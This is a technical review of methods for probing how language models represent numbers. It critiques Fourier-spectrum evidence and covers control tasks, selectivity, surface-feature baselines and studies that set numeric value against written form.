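*Convergent Evolution* shows that a peak in a Fourier spectrum is not direct evidence that a model has learned something about numbers. It reports peaks, or "spikes", at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the spectra for Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, several models that aren't transformers, and old word embeddings such as GloVe. The same spikes appear without any model when each number is represented only by how often it occurs in the training text.

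The likely reason is that people write round numbers more often. Suppose numbers ending in 0 are twice as common as the rest, which are all equally common. The frequencies then repeat every ten numbers and the spectrum has spikes at periods of 10, 5 and 2, but frequency doesn't distinguish a number ending in 3 from one ending in 7.

The paper's main theorem makes the gap precise. Write $e(n)$ for the embedding of $n$, for the $N$ numbers from 0 to $N-1$, and let

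$$\Phi_T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{T-1}\Bigl\lVert \sum_{n<N} e^{-2\pi i \ell n/T}\, e(n) \Bigr\rVert^2.$$

$\Phi_T$ is the total power at period $T$ and its fractions $T/2$, $T/3$ and so on. Now group the numbers by their remainder modulo $T$ and average the embeddings in each group. The variance of these averages turns out to be exactly $\Phi_T / N$. Two things follow:

- If $\Phi_T = 0$, all the averages coincide and a linear probe for the remainder does no better than chance.
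- However large $\Phi_T$ is, there are embeddings with that much power on which no linear classifier beats chance by more than a tiny margin.

The first part holds for probes fitted by logistic regression or least squares, which depend on the averages, but a hand-picked threshold can do better. If three even numbers lie at −1, −1 and 2 and three odd numbers lie at 0, both averages are 0, but a threshold at −0.5 classifies five of the six correctly.

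The proof of the second part uses embeddings with a single entry,

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod T) + B\,\lfloor n/T \rfloor,$$

where $\lfloor n/T \rfloor$ counts the complete cycles below $n$. Take $T = 10$ and $A = 5$. With $B = 0.03$, 375 lies at 26.11, and all numbers below 1,000 that end in 5 lie between 25 and 28. Those ending in 6 start at 30, so a linear classifier separates the digits perfectly. With $B = 31$, 375 lies at 1,172, 376 at 1,177 and 380 at 1,178, and the final digits are mixed along the whole line. The averages for neighbouring digits are still 5 apart, so $\Phi_{10}$ hasn't changed and the spike remains. But the best linear classifier now gets only about 11% right.

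The second case equals $3.1\,n + 1.9\,(n \bmod 10)$, a magnitude coordinate plus a small term that repeats every 10 integers. A model could therefore represent little besides size and still have a spike at 10.

Trained networks show the same gap. The researchers trained models of around 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text and scored linear probes with Cohen's kappa, which rescales accuracy so that chance is 0 and perfection is 100:

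$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}.$$

For the last digit, the transformer's embeddings gave a $\kappa$ of 85, or about 87% correct on held-out numbers. Gated DeltaNet, a newer type of recurrent network, gave 78. The LSTM was at chance, although its power at period 10 was larger than the transformer's. Recovering the digit depends on the variance between the digits' averages relative to the variance within each digit's group, in the same direction. In the best direction, this ratio was about a hundred times smaller for the LSTM. Adding shortcuts that carry each layer's input past the layer raised the LSTM's $\kappa$ to 39, so its failure came from the architecture, not the data.

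### Where readable remainders come from

To find out what in the text produces readable remainders, the researchers changed the training data, or how much of it the transformer could see at once, and trained again:

| Training condition | $\kappa$ for the last digit |
| --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 85 |
| At most 8 number tokens can interact | 77 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72 |
| At most 2 number tokens can interact | 53 |
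| Windows of 8 tokens | 52 |
| Number tokens can't interact | 45 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 41 |
| Numbers replaced by a sequence from other documents | 29 |
| Each number replaced by a random draw | chance |

The spikes were nearly the same in every row, but the probe's accuracy depended on which words and which other numbers appeared near a number, and no single source of information accounts for all of it. Replacing the numbers with a sequence from elsewhere, which keeps the order in which numbers follow one another but breaks their link to the words, lowered accuracy more than shrinking the window to two tokens did.

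This weakens any argument that infers a numerical code from a spectrum. If a model trained on randomly drawn numbers has the same spikes as a normal one, then eight models' shared top frequencies can't show that they represent value in the same way. Such an argument also needs, at minimum, a probe for the remainder, tested on held-out numbers. Comparing the model's spectrum with that of the raw token frequencies would also help.

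In large pretrained models, the probes do succeed for the remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. The other remainders are more revealing, because they don't follow from the last digit:

| Model | mod 3 | mod 4 | mod 7 | mod 9 | mod 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | chance | 65 | chance | chance | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34 | 96 | chance | chance | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100 | 82 | chance | 11 | 100 |
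| DeepSeek-V3 | 99 | 98 | 84 | 92 | 100 |

The remainder modulo 3 depends on all the digits together. In a one-hot digit code, the average representations for the three remainders are nearly the same, so a linear probe would perform close to chance. It would do no better if numbers were encoded along a line by magnitude. Llama 3 8B's embeddings must therefore contain something besides a one-hot digit code and a magnitude line. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, even encodes the remainders modulo 7 and 9, which suggests that results from models of 7 to 9 billion parameters may understate what larger ones encode.

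The paper's test on longer numbers is less informative. The researchers probed the last token of numbers up to 999,999 and got a $\kappa$ of 99 modulo 10, 98.5 modulo 100 and 92 modulo 1,000 for Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 splits a six-digit number into two groups of three, so the last token already contains the digits that determine these remainders. If they drew the numbers evenly, 90% of them had six digits. The researchers call this a harder test because the model has to carry information across tokens, but the probe did no better than chance on the remainder modulo 7, which does require the earlier token.

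### Addition, tokenizers and number bases

Models can also develop readable remainders without training on text. The researchers trained transformers from scratch on addition alone, with a tokenizer that groups digits in threes. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the embeddings' spectra had sharp spikes and probes recovered the remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly, with either of two training algorithms. When all numbers and sums were below 1,000, the spectra differed from run to run and the probes stayed near chance.

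The tokenizer explains the difference. In a long addition, the model has to produce each group of three digits as

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \text{carry}) \bmod 1000,$$

so every output token is a problem about remainders. If each number is a single token and no sum reaches 1,000, nothing ever wraps around, and the model can solve the task without remainders. A further experiment with six-digit additions supports this. Remainders became readable with three-digit tokens, but not with a tokenizer that gave most of the numbers a single token each.

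The number base affects which remainders a probe can recover. When a model was trained on addition in base 15, probes perfectly recovered remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15, instead of 2, 5 and 10 as in base 10. In base 16, the spikes fell at arbitrary periods and the probes failed. They couldn't recover whether a number was even from the embeddings, although the last digit determines this. The researchers believe the bases differ because 10 and 15 are products of two different primes, which lets a model split the problem into two smaller ones, while 16 is a power of 2. This explanation is tentative because they tested only one power of 2.

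## Control tasks and baselines for number probes

A probe's score has to be compared with a baseline, and chance or a constant guess is often too easy to beat. Researchers first ran into this problem when probing for grammar. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when studies looked for properties such as syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much of a score a probe could get by memorizing.

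### Random labels for words

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. If "dog" occurs in both the training and the test sentences, the probe may have learned only that activations at "dog" go with "noun". It would then label "dog" correctly in the test sentences even if the activations contained nothing about grammar.

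Hewitt and Liang build a control task by giving each distinct word a random label that stays the same in every sentence. "Dog" might always be labeled an adverb, and "ran" a pronoun. They draw these labels in the same proportions as the real part-of-speech labels and train the same kind of probe on them. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. Selectivity is the probe's score on the real task minus its score on the control task.

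Suppose one probe gets 95% on the real task and 90% on the control task, while another gets 94% and 65%. The first has a selectivity of 5 points and could have reached most of its score by memorizing. The second has a selectivity of 29 points, so its real-task score is better evidence about the activations. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy, which is one reason linear probes are popular.

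### Random values for numbers

The numerical version gives each number a fixed random value, most simply by shuffling the true values among the numbers. Suppose a dataset contains only four numbers, each in ten sentences, and eight of the ten sentences go into training:

| Number | Real target | Control target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 12 | 375 |
| 47 | 47 | 12 |
| 375 | 375 | 806 |
| 806 | 806 | 47 |

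If the activation is an arbitrary label with one entry per number, a linear probe learns one weight for each number. It predicts both the real and control targets perfectly on the test sentences, so its selectivity is 0, which shows that the probe can succeed by memorizing a target for each number. If the activation holds only a magnitude coordinate, the probe still predicts the real targets perfectly, but the best straight line through the control targets has an $R^2$ of 0.01, which gives a selectivity of 0.99.

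With real activations, a probe that has more weights than there are different numbers can also fit random values, so its control score may be close to 1 even if the activations contain a perfect magnitude coordinate. Low selectivity therefore shows only that the probe could have memorized the values.

Selectivity can be negative even when the activation contains the real property. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, found this in Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They probed for how deep a word sits in its sentence's grammatical structure, and how far it is from the word it depends on. The control label is easier to read because it depends only on the word, while both of these properties depend on the rest of the sentence. The same could happen to a probe for the sum of 123 and 456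 if the control value depends only on the last number, 456.

### When the test numbers are new

Control tasks work because the same words or numbers occur in training and testing. If 375 is held out, its random value is unrelated to any value in the training data, so no probe can predict it better than chance.

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how often a letter occurs in a word, using Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They argue that control tasks don't apply to their study because no word appeared in both a probe's training set and its test set, so the probe had no stored label to look up. They add that Hewitt and Liang themselves accept this kind of split as a remedy for memorization.

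Wang and colleagues ran control tasks for probes that predict a quantity, such as the log frequency of a token or token pair, using different tokens or pairs in the training and test sets. The control $R^2$ was negative throughout the models' training, so selectivity, which is the real score minus the control score, was higher than the real score. For some tasks it was above 1, although $R^2$ itself can't exceed 1.

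A short calculation shows why. Suppose the control probe's predictions have the right mean but are unrelated to the test values, and that their variance is $v$ times the variance of those values. The two variances add up in the squared error, so

$$R^2_{\text{control}} = 1 - (1 + v) = -v.$$

A probe that always guesses the mean has $v = 0$ and scores 0. A probe that fits the noise in its training data makes scattered predictions on new numbers, so its $v$ is larger. If $v = 0.3$ and the real $R^2$ is 0.95, selectivity is 1.25. Weakening the penalty on large weights would make the control predictions more scattered and could increase selectivity further, so a probe can get a higher selectivity by overfitting, which the measure was meant to detect.

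With held-out numbers, selectivity is therefore the real score plus a quantity that carries no information about the activations. Wang and colleagues find that their selectivity curve is often nearly the real score's curve shifted vertically. This matters little in their study, which is mainly about when a score rises fastest, but it would matter if someone reported selectivity as the quality of a number probe.

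A negative $R^2$ can also come from the training procedure. When Wang and colleagues didn't subtract the average from their targets, three of their real tasks had a median $R^2$ between −1.19 and −2.99, although the predictions correlated with the targets about as well as when they did. The probe's constant term moved by only about 0.001 per training step and never reached the average. Base-2 logarithms of numbers with two to ten digits average about 19, so a number probe trained in the same way could fail for this reason alone. Solving ridge regression directly, with no penalty on the constant, avoids the problem.

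The control task is still useful on held-out numbers as a check for mistakes. If a probe can predict their random values, the same numbers must be in both the training and test sets. Kadlčík and colleagues ran a check of this kind with shuffled embeddings. Their probes scored 0, which was almost certain if the split was correct.

### What a held-out split leaves open

Datta and colleagues are right that their split prevents a probe from looking up a word's label. But they go further and say that a probe that tried to memorize would perform at chance on new words, and that their results reflect what the activations really contain. This is too strong. Long words tend to contain more copies of any given letter, so a probe that recovered only a word's length would beat chance. And when they probed whole words, the words were new but the tokens in them could recur. The number of i's in a word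 is the sum of the i's in its tokens, so a probe could memorize a count for each token and add them up. (Their probes on single tokens avoid this second problem, because there the test tokens were new as well.)

Number probes have the same gap, because what a probe learns about length and digits carries over to new numbers. To test for these, a researcher has to compare the probe with something other than random labels. The last column of this table separates comparisons that researchers have already made on numbers from proposals:

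| Comparison | What it helps rule out | Use on numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictor given the digit count | Length alone | Zhu and colleagues, in a similar form |
| Predictor given length and first digit | Length and leading digit | Proposal |
| Predictor given one-hot digits | Nothing, if it already scores perfectly | Proposal |
| Values shuffled within each length | Length, and memorization if numbers repeat | Proposal |
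| Same probe on the embedding layer | Information from the last token alone | Kadlčík and colleagues probe embeddings, but not as a baseline |
| Same probe on an untrained network | Spelling and network design | Wallace and colleagues, with a character-level network |
| Held-out range | Separate, unordered digit labels | Wallace and colleagues, with numbers above the training range |
| Probe limited to a few dimensions | Memorization, and some digit codes | AlQuabeh and colleagues use one dimension, to measure spacing |

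### Predictors based on surface features

For a baseline that doesn't use the language model, the researcher trains a predictor on a few properties of the written number and scores it on the same test set as the probe.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Their probe read Pythia-410M's activation just before a verb and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural. The probe was right about 93% of the time. Always guessing the more common answer was right 66.9% of the time, and a predictor that used only the last token before the verb was right 84.7% of the time. The probe therefore beat the constant guess by about 26 points but the last-token predictor by only about 8.

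For numbers of two to ten digits, the earlier baseline that uses only length and first digit has an $R^2$ of 0.9998 and a median relative error of 4.7%. A value probe's score is evidence of finer information only if it beats these figures, not just an $R^2$ of 0. On the integers from 0 to 999, a predictor given one-hot digits is already exact, so no value probe can beat it.

A researcher can also remove the part of the target that surface features explain. Wang and colleagues did this for word sequences. The probability of a word given the previous two words depends partly on its probability given the previous word alone, so a probe could score well by recovering only the latter. They therefore also probed for what the earlier of the two words adds. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the best $R^2$ was 0.76 for the probability given both words and 0.18 for the earlier word's contribution.

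One could subtract from each number's logarithm the average logarithm of numbers with the same length and first digit, which for 375 are the numbers from 300 to 399. A baseline predictor given only length and first digit would then have an $R^2$ of 0. A probe with normally distributed errors and a median error of 2.3%, the figure that Yuchi and colleagues report for Mistral 7B, would have an $R^2$ of about 0.86. On the full logarithm, the probe's $R^2$ would be 0.99997, barely different from the baseline's 0.9998. The new target still depends on the second digit, so one might repeat the test using averages for numbers with the same length and first two digits.

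Frequency needs a check of its own, such as Cacioli's frequency-matched nouns or the raw token frequencies in *Convergent Evolution*.

### Shuffling values within each length

A control task can preserve the link between digit count and magnitude by shuffling the true values only among numbers with the same number of digits. For example, 375 may get the value 812 but never 47 or 1,204. For held-out numbers, a probe trained on the shuffled values can still predict the right order of magnitude, but not anything more precise.

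Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, use a control of this form for a different property. They saved activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B as the models solved problems step by step. They then inserted each activation into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. Activations from earlier in the reasoning led to correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe could predict success from position alone.

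One study compared its probe with two control probes. For the "origin" control, all activations at the same position got the same random label. For the "within-position" control, the real labels were shuffled among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. A probe's score is how often it ranks an activation that succeeded above one that failed, so chance is 0.5. In Llama 3.1 8B, the real probe averaged 0.84 over 25 tasks, compared with 0.62 for the origin control and 0.55 for the within-position control. The success rate of each position therefore explains only a small part of the real probe's score.

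When they tested a probe on a different task from the one it was trained on, they dropped the origin control because the two tasks' random labels are unrelated. They kept the within-position control because a tendency to succeed at early positions can carry over to the new task. The same reasoning applies to held-out numbers. A probe can't predict the random value for 375 from other numbers, but it can predict its length category, so the length-preserving control remains informative.

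On numbers of two to ten digits, this control should score about as well as length alone, with an $R^2$ of 0.990. If the real probe scores 0.998, its selectivity is only 0.008, which is a much better measure of what the probe adds than 0.998 alone. Shuffling only among numbers that share both length and first digit would also control for the first digit.

Zhu and colleagues came close to this control by probing for a third number that was as long as the two in the question but didn't appear in it. They drew this number at random, so it wasn't tied to a particular input number. A fixed shuffle would also reveal memorization if the same numbers occurred in training and testing.

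### The embedding layer and untrained networks

Running the same probe on the last token's embedding shows how much of the probed information was present before the first layer. How useful this baseline is depends on the tokenizer. In Mistral 7B, the last embedding reflects only the last digit, so a probe for the number's value should fail there, and a good score at layer 10 shows that the layers have added information about the value. In Llama 3 8B, the units digit can already be read from the embedding, so a successful units-digit probe at layer 10 shows that the information is still present, but not that the layers computed anything.

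An untrained network has the same tokenizer and architecture as the trained model but random weights. In an untrained Llama 3 8B, the vector for 375 would have no systematic relation to the vectors for 374 and 376, so a probe should fail on held-out numbers below 1,000. This baseline would therefore add little to a test that already holds out numbers. In an untrained Mistral 7B, every number is made of the same ten random digit vectors, which attention mixes at the last position. A probe might learn each digit's contribution from the training numbers and apply it to new ones.

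Wallace and colleagues' untrained character-level network did better than GloVe's trained vectors on the range 0 to 999. A value probe's score on Mistral 7B would therefore be more convincing if it were reported with the score for the same architecture with random weights. If the two scores were close, the probe's success would be little evidence of what the model learned in training.

### Holding out a range

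When numbers are split at random into training and test sets, a probe can reuse what it learned about each digit from other numbers. Holding out every number from 700 to 799, the test suggested earlier for detecting a magnitude coordinate, prevents this for the hundreds digit. If the activations contain only a one-hot code for each digit, ridge regression leaves the weight for the missing hundreds digit 7 at zero. With a weak penalty and an unpenalized constant, the probe treats the missing digit as the average of the other hundreds digits, so it predicts about 497 for 775 and between 422 and 521 for the whole block. If the activations contain a magnitude coordinate, the same procedure predicts 775.

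Wallace and colleagues also tested their probes on numbers larger than any in the training data, and the probes did much worse on these than on held-out numbers from inside the range. Such a failure is harder to interpret than a success, because the activations may lack a magnitude coordinate or the probe may have learned features that track size only within its training range.

A probe's success on one held-out block of a hundred isn't conclusive, since ordered digit vectors could also produce it. Holding out each block in turn would provide more information, because a probe that interpolates between neighbouring digits may cope with a missing hundreds digit of 7 but do worse at the ends of the range. Leaving out a whole length, such as all seven-digit numbers, would test whether the probe depends on having seen that length.

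### Limiting the probe's dimensions

Hewitt and Liang found that restricting a probe's size could make it more selective. For a linear number probe, the simplest restriction is to keep only the first $k$ principal components of the activations. With random values for $n$ numbers, a probe on $k$ components has an average training $R^2$ of

$$\frac{k}{n-1}.$$

With 20 components and 1,000 numbers, this is 0.02, so the probe can hardly memorize anything, even if numbers repeat.

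Limiting the number of components a probe can use may help to separate digits from magnitude. If each digit of the integers 0 to 999 is one-hot encoded, the code varies equally in 27 directions, nine for each digit. A value probe that uses ten of these directions, chosen at random, has an average $R^2$ of $10/27$, or 0.37. If a magnitude coordinate dominates the activations instead, the probe can recover the value from one component.

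A probe restricted to the top $k$ principal components could miss a precise magnitude coordinate if it lies in a direction where the model's activations vary little. The probe could also wrongly suggest a magnitude coordinate if the model represents only digits but their vectors are arranged in numerical order, because a few components could then capture most of the number's value. The curve of scores as $k$ increases is therefore more useful than the score at a single $k$.

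### The amount of information and the cost of reading it

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to preferring selective probes. They argue that a probe is meant to estimate how much information an activation contains about a property. A weak probe underestimates this amount, so they recommend using the best probe available, however complex. Datta and colleagues note this objection, but their own case against control tasks is based on the split.

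For numbers, the objection is correct, but it leads to a measure that can't distinguish magnitude from digit identity. An activation that identifies the number contains as much information about its shuffled value as about its real one. Selectivity measured in terms of information would therefore be 0 whether the activation encodes the number as digits, a magnitude coordinate or an arbitrary label.

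Pimentel and colleagues suggest measuring how much more information an activation provides than a simpler representation, such as a word vector that ignores context. For a single-token number in Llama 3 8B, the gain over the embedding would be 0, because the embedding already identifies the number. Magnitude and digits differ in the form of the information, which a measure of its amount doesn't capture.

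Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, account for the effort of extracting the information. Suppose two people have the activations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. In the "online" version of the method, the sender transmits a first batch of labels without using the activations. Both people then train the same probe on that batch and use its predictions to encode the next batch in fewer bits. They retrain the probe after each batch until all the labels have been sent. The total number of bits is small if the probe learns the rule from a few examples.

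Take the integers from 0 to 999 in ten sentences each, and suppose the activations contain no noise. Sending 10,000 values without a probe costs about 10 bits each, or 100,000 bits in total. In an ideal case, the totals would be roughly as follows:

| Content of the activation | Different numbers needed | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arbitrary label | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| One-hot digits | At least 28 | At least 280 |
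| Magnitude coordinate | 2 | 20 |

All three would predict these sentences perfectly after enough training, so accuracy wouldn't separate them. Description length does, and it could in principle distinguish digits from magnitude even where a random held-out split can't.

The difference between 20 and 280 bits may be hard to detect in practice. A probe with 4,096 weights needs many examples to find the right direction among the irrelevant ones, and this could obscure the difference. Applying the method to number probes is still only a proposal, but a simpler version would be easy to try. Wang and colleagues retrained their part-of-speech probes for Pythia-410M on a quarter, a sixteenth and a sixty-fourth of the data, and accuracy fell only from 82% to 80%, 77% and 72% respectively. Plotting a value probe's performance on unseen integers against the number of different integers in its training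 data would show how quickly it learns to generalize.

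## Numbers whose value and written form come apart

The digits of an ordinary numeral determine its value, so a digit code can be mistaken for a magnitude coordinate on almost any test set, even one made up of held-out numbers. Researchers have therefore looked for cases in which the value and the written form lead to different predictions. They have compared numbers that look alike but differ in size, written the same value in two notations, and probed for quantities that don't appear in the text.

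### Similar strings with different values

Changing 331 to 231 takes one character substitution and changing it to 357 takes two, so 231 is closer by edit distance even though 357 is much closer in value. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) studied which kind of closeness affects language models' similarity ratings. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Mixtral 8x22B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1.

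They then tried to explain the ratings with edit distance and a logarithmic distance:

$$d(x, y) = 1 - e^{-|\log x - \log y|} = 1 - \frac{\min(x, y)}{\max(x, y)}.$$

(They add a tiny constant to each number so that the formula works for 0.) This distance depends only on the ratio of the two numbers:

| Compared with 331 | Difference | Logarithmic distance | Edit distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
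| 231 | 100 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 357 | 26 | 0.07 | 2 |

Averaged over the six models, the two distances together explained the ratings with an $R^2$ of 0.726. In two further versions of the prompt, each number stood inside int() or str(), which programmers use to mark something as an integer or as a piece of text. The last column of this table is the difference between the first two:

| Prompt | Both distances | Logarithmic alone | Edit alone | Added by edit distance |
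| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain numbers | 0.726 | 0.608 | 0.214 | 0.118 |
| int() | 0.721 | 0.645 | 0.157 | 0.076 |
| str() | 0.620 | 0.411 | 0.310 | 0.209 |

The context changes how much the spelling matters, but edit distance still matters somewhat when the prompt marks the numbers as integers. This is true even in the Llama models, which have a single token for each of these numbers and so must have learned from text which digits the numbers share.

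The ratings are weaker evidence about how a model represents size, because "similar" is ambiguous. A person might reasonably call 331 and 231 similar because of their digits. When Marjieh and colleagues instead asked GPT-4o how "close" the numbers were, its ratings moved towards the int() pattern, though the spelling still affected them slightly.

They also wrote the same numbers in base 4 and base 8 and named the base in the prompt. They reasoned that if a model relies on edit distance, the effect should persist in unusual bases. In Llama 3.1 70B, edit distance alone explained 11% of the variance in base 10 and 37% in base 4, while the share for logarithmic distance fell from 78% to 34%. But a model could also produce this result by reading the numbers as decimal. In base 4, 333 and 1000 are the neighbouring numbers 63 and 64. A model that read them as decimal would rate them as far apart,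 and their edit distance is also large because they share no digits. Some of the apparent effect of spelling could therefore come from the size the numbers would have in base 10.

### The test-tube problem

Marjieh and colleagues removed much of the ambiguity by giving the models a practical problem, in which someone needs a compound at a certain concentration and must choose the more similar of two test tubes. For a target of 331 parts per million, the tubes might contain 231 and 357. The wrong option, here 231, is always the target with its first digit lowered by 1. The right option, here 357, keeps the target's first digit and replaces the others with digits that appear in neither the target nor the wrong option.

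| Model | Wrong, three digits | Wrong, five digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.9% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.4% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.02% | 0.41% |

These error rates are averages over both orders of the two tubes. A model that guessed, or that always chose the tube in the same position, would be wrong 50% of the time. A preference for the look-alike number would push the rate above 50%, so the rates for Llama 3.1 8B don't show that it has one. The model could also make these errors because it represents size imprecisely. In the three-digit problems, the wrong option is always 100 away from the target, but the right one can be up to 88 away, as in a choice between 899 and 911 for a target of 999.

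A control would separate these explanations. For the target 331, the choices could be 229 and 357. The number 229 is about as far from 331 as 231 is, but it shares no digit with 331 in any place. If Llama 3.1 8B made nearly as many errors on such problems, shared digits would not be the cause.

Even with that control, the design distinguishes numerical size only from the number of matching characters. A model that weights digits by place value would also choose correctly, so a correct choice could come from either a magnitude coordinate or a digit code.

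### Probes for the distance between two numbers

Marjieh and colleagues also trained two linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the colon after "Rating:", just before the model answers. These probes predict how far apart the two numbers in the prompt are, whereas the probes described so far predict a number. They trained the value probe to predict logarithmic distance and the string probe to predict edit distance.

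The researchers trained both on 9,500 random pairs from 0 to 999 and tested them on all pairs of numbers below 500, using layer 25. The correlations were:

| | Logarithmic distance | Edit distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value probe | 0.917 | 0.393 |
| String probe | 0.527 | 0.650 |

The activation therefore contains information about both kinds of distance, and the distance in value is easier to decode than the distance in spelling. The split was by pair, so the individual numbers in the test pairs had mostly appeared in training. This matters less than it would for a probe that predicts a single number's value. If the activation were just a code for one number plus a code for the other, the probe could only add a contribution from each number. For numbers spread evenly over a range, the best such sum has a correlation of 0.67 with logarithmic distance (it beats chance because small numbers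 are far from most others on this scale). The value-distance probe's 0.917 is well above that, so the activation must also contain information about how the two numbers relate.

The off-target correlations, 0.393 and 0.527, need more care. Marjieh and colleagues take them as a sign that the model entangles strings and numbers. Some overlap is inevitable because the two distances are themselves correlated, at 0.266. A least-squares probe increases the overlap, because when it can't read its target exactly, it relies on anything related to the target. If logarithmic distance were perfectly readable, an ideal string probe with a score of 0.650 would correlate with it at $0.266/0.650 = 0.41$. By the same reasoning, the value probe would correlate with edit distance at $0.266/0.917 = 0.29$. Both measured values are higher, so there is probably some real entanglement, but less than the raw correlations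 suggest. (The calculation is approximate because the training and test pairs came from different ranges.)

Size and spelling could be entangled at the colon without being entangled in the activations for the numbers themselves. By the colon, the model has probably begun to form its rating, which depends on both, so the output of a probe that recovered this rating would correlate with both distances. To find out how the model represents 331, a researcher would have to probe the activation at 331.

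### Vectors for whole texts

An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, and search systems compare these vectors to find texts with similar meanings. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) tested 24 embedding models, including several built from language models. They drew 50 random integers and 50 random decimals between −1,000 and 1,000, compared the vectors of every pair, and checked whether the similarities followed the edit distance between the two strings or the difference in value between the two numbers.

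In 19 of the 24 models, similarity tracked the numbers' written form more closely than their value. This count covers all pairs, and mixing integers with five-place decimals may affect it, since a long string differs from a short one whatever their values. Among integer pairs, which avoid this problem, character overlap predicted similarity better than value did in all 24 models. In Qwen3-Embedding-8B, for example, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau, from −1 to 1) was 0.50 for character overlap and 0.25 for value. Among decimal pairs, value predicted similarity better than character overlap did in nine models.

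These similarities, like Cacioli's distances between activations, could miss a component that encodes size but contributes little to the whole vector. Opitz and Michail tried to rule this out by training a linear probe to predict the distance between two measurements, such as "2 meters" and "7 meters", from their vectors. The average rank correlation rose only from 0.33 to 0.36, and they conclude that the vectors are not simply miscalibrated.

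However, their probe could easily have missed a magnitude coordinate. Its input was the absolute difference between the two vectors in each entry, and it could only compute a weighted sum of these differences. If a magnitude direction is spread over hundreds of entries, measuring the difference along it requires a weighted sum of the signed differences before taking the absolute value. The probe can't recover that sum without the signs. Predicting the value from each vector separately, as Wallace and colleagues did with older embeddings, would be a more direct test.

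Developers also train embedding models to judge whether texts are similar, and shared characters often help find product codes, dates and version numbers. The study shows that a model can represent numbers mainly by their spelling, but it doesn't show that a model trained to predict text does the same.

### The same value in two notations

The opposite approach keeps the value fixed and changes how it is written. If a probe trained on numerals like 570 also works on "5.7 × 10^2", it can't depend only on features of ordinary numerals.

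The magnitude probes of Yuchi and colleagues come from questions that ask which of two numbers is larger. They generated 1,400 pairs for each length from two to nine digits, then converted one number in each pair to scientific notation. The probes predict the base-2 logarithm of each number from the activation at its last token. In Mistral 7B, three versions gave the following results:

| Trained on | Tested on | $R^2$ |
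| --- | --- | --- |
| Both notations | Both notations | above 0.998 |
| Ordinary numerals | Scientific notation | 0.56 |
| Scientific notation | Ordinary numerals | 0.34 |

The result in the first row could come from a single magnitude coordinate that both notations share or from two separate codes. Yuchi and colleagues describe one linear projection that encodes the size of both kinds of numeral. But suppose ordinary numerals vary only in one part of the activation and numerals in scientific notation only in another. A probe trained on both can weight each part suitably and recover size perfectly in either notation, even though the model has no common measure of size.

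The transfer results are more informative. If the model encoded the two notations completely separately, a probe trained on one would output the same value for every number in the other, and its $R^2$ would be 0 or lower. The scores are clearly above that, so some of what the probe learns carries over to the other notation. But they are poor for numbers that cover eight orders of magnitude. If the numbers of each length are evenly spread, an $R^2$ of 0.56 means that predictions are typically off by a factor of 34, and an $R^2$ of 0.34 means a factor of 75.

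A low $R^2$ here might overstate the failure. If the probe put every scientific-notation number in the right order but shifted all its estimates by a factor of 34, its $R^2$ would also be about 0.56. The two notations would then share a direction and differ only by a constant. The correlation would show whether this happened, but Yuchi and colleagues give only $R^2$ for the transfer test. The choice of layer could also matter, because they selected the best layer for each probe separately, and the best probes for scientific notation were near the top of the model. If the model computes the size of "5.7 × 10^2" in a later layer than the size of 570, a probe for ordinary numerals may read a layer where the size of "5.7 × 10^2" is not yet available.

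Yuchi and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to training data that doesn't determine which feature the probe learns. Among ordinary numerals, the number of digits closely tracks size, so a probe trained only on these numerals could learn either feature. So neither failure to transfer nor success on mixed training data settles whether notations share a magnitude coordinate. Training on two notations and testing on a third would be more convincing. Levy and Geva come closer to this by testing digit probes on number words without extra training.

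### Does the exponent explain the score?

The last token is a much better clue to a number's size in scientific notation than in an ordinary numeral. In Mistral 7B, the last token of 570 is "0", which is no clue to its size. The last token of "5.7 × 10^2" is the exponent, "2", which alone is enough to place the number between 100 and 1,000. A probe can recover this range from the token's embedding, before the model has combined the exponent with the 5.7.

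The exponent is enough for a high $R^2$, just as length is for ordinary numerals. If the exponents from 1 to 8 are equally common and the numbers of each length are evenly spread, a predictor that uses only the exponent has an $R^2$ of about 0.988. But its median relative error would be about 58%, compared with 2.3% for the mixed probe, so the exponent alone can't explain the result. The 2.3% covers both notations, so the errors may be smaller for ordinary numerals and larger for scientific notation. Separate figures would be more useful.

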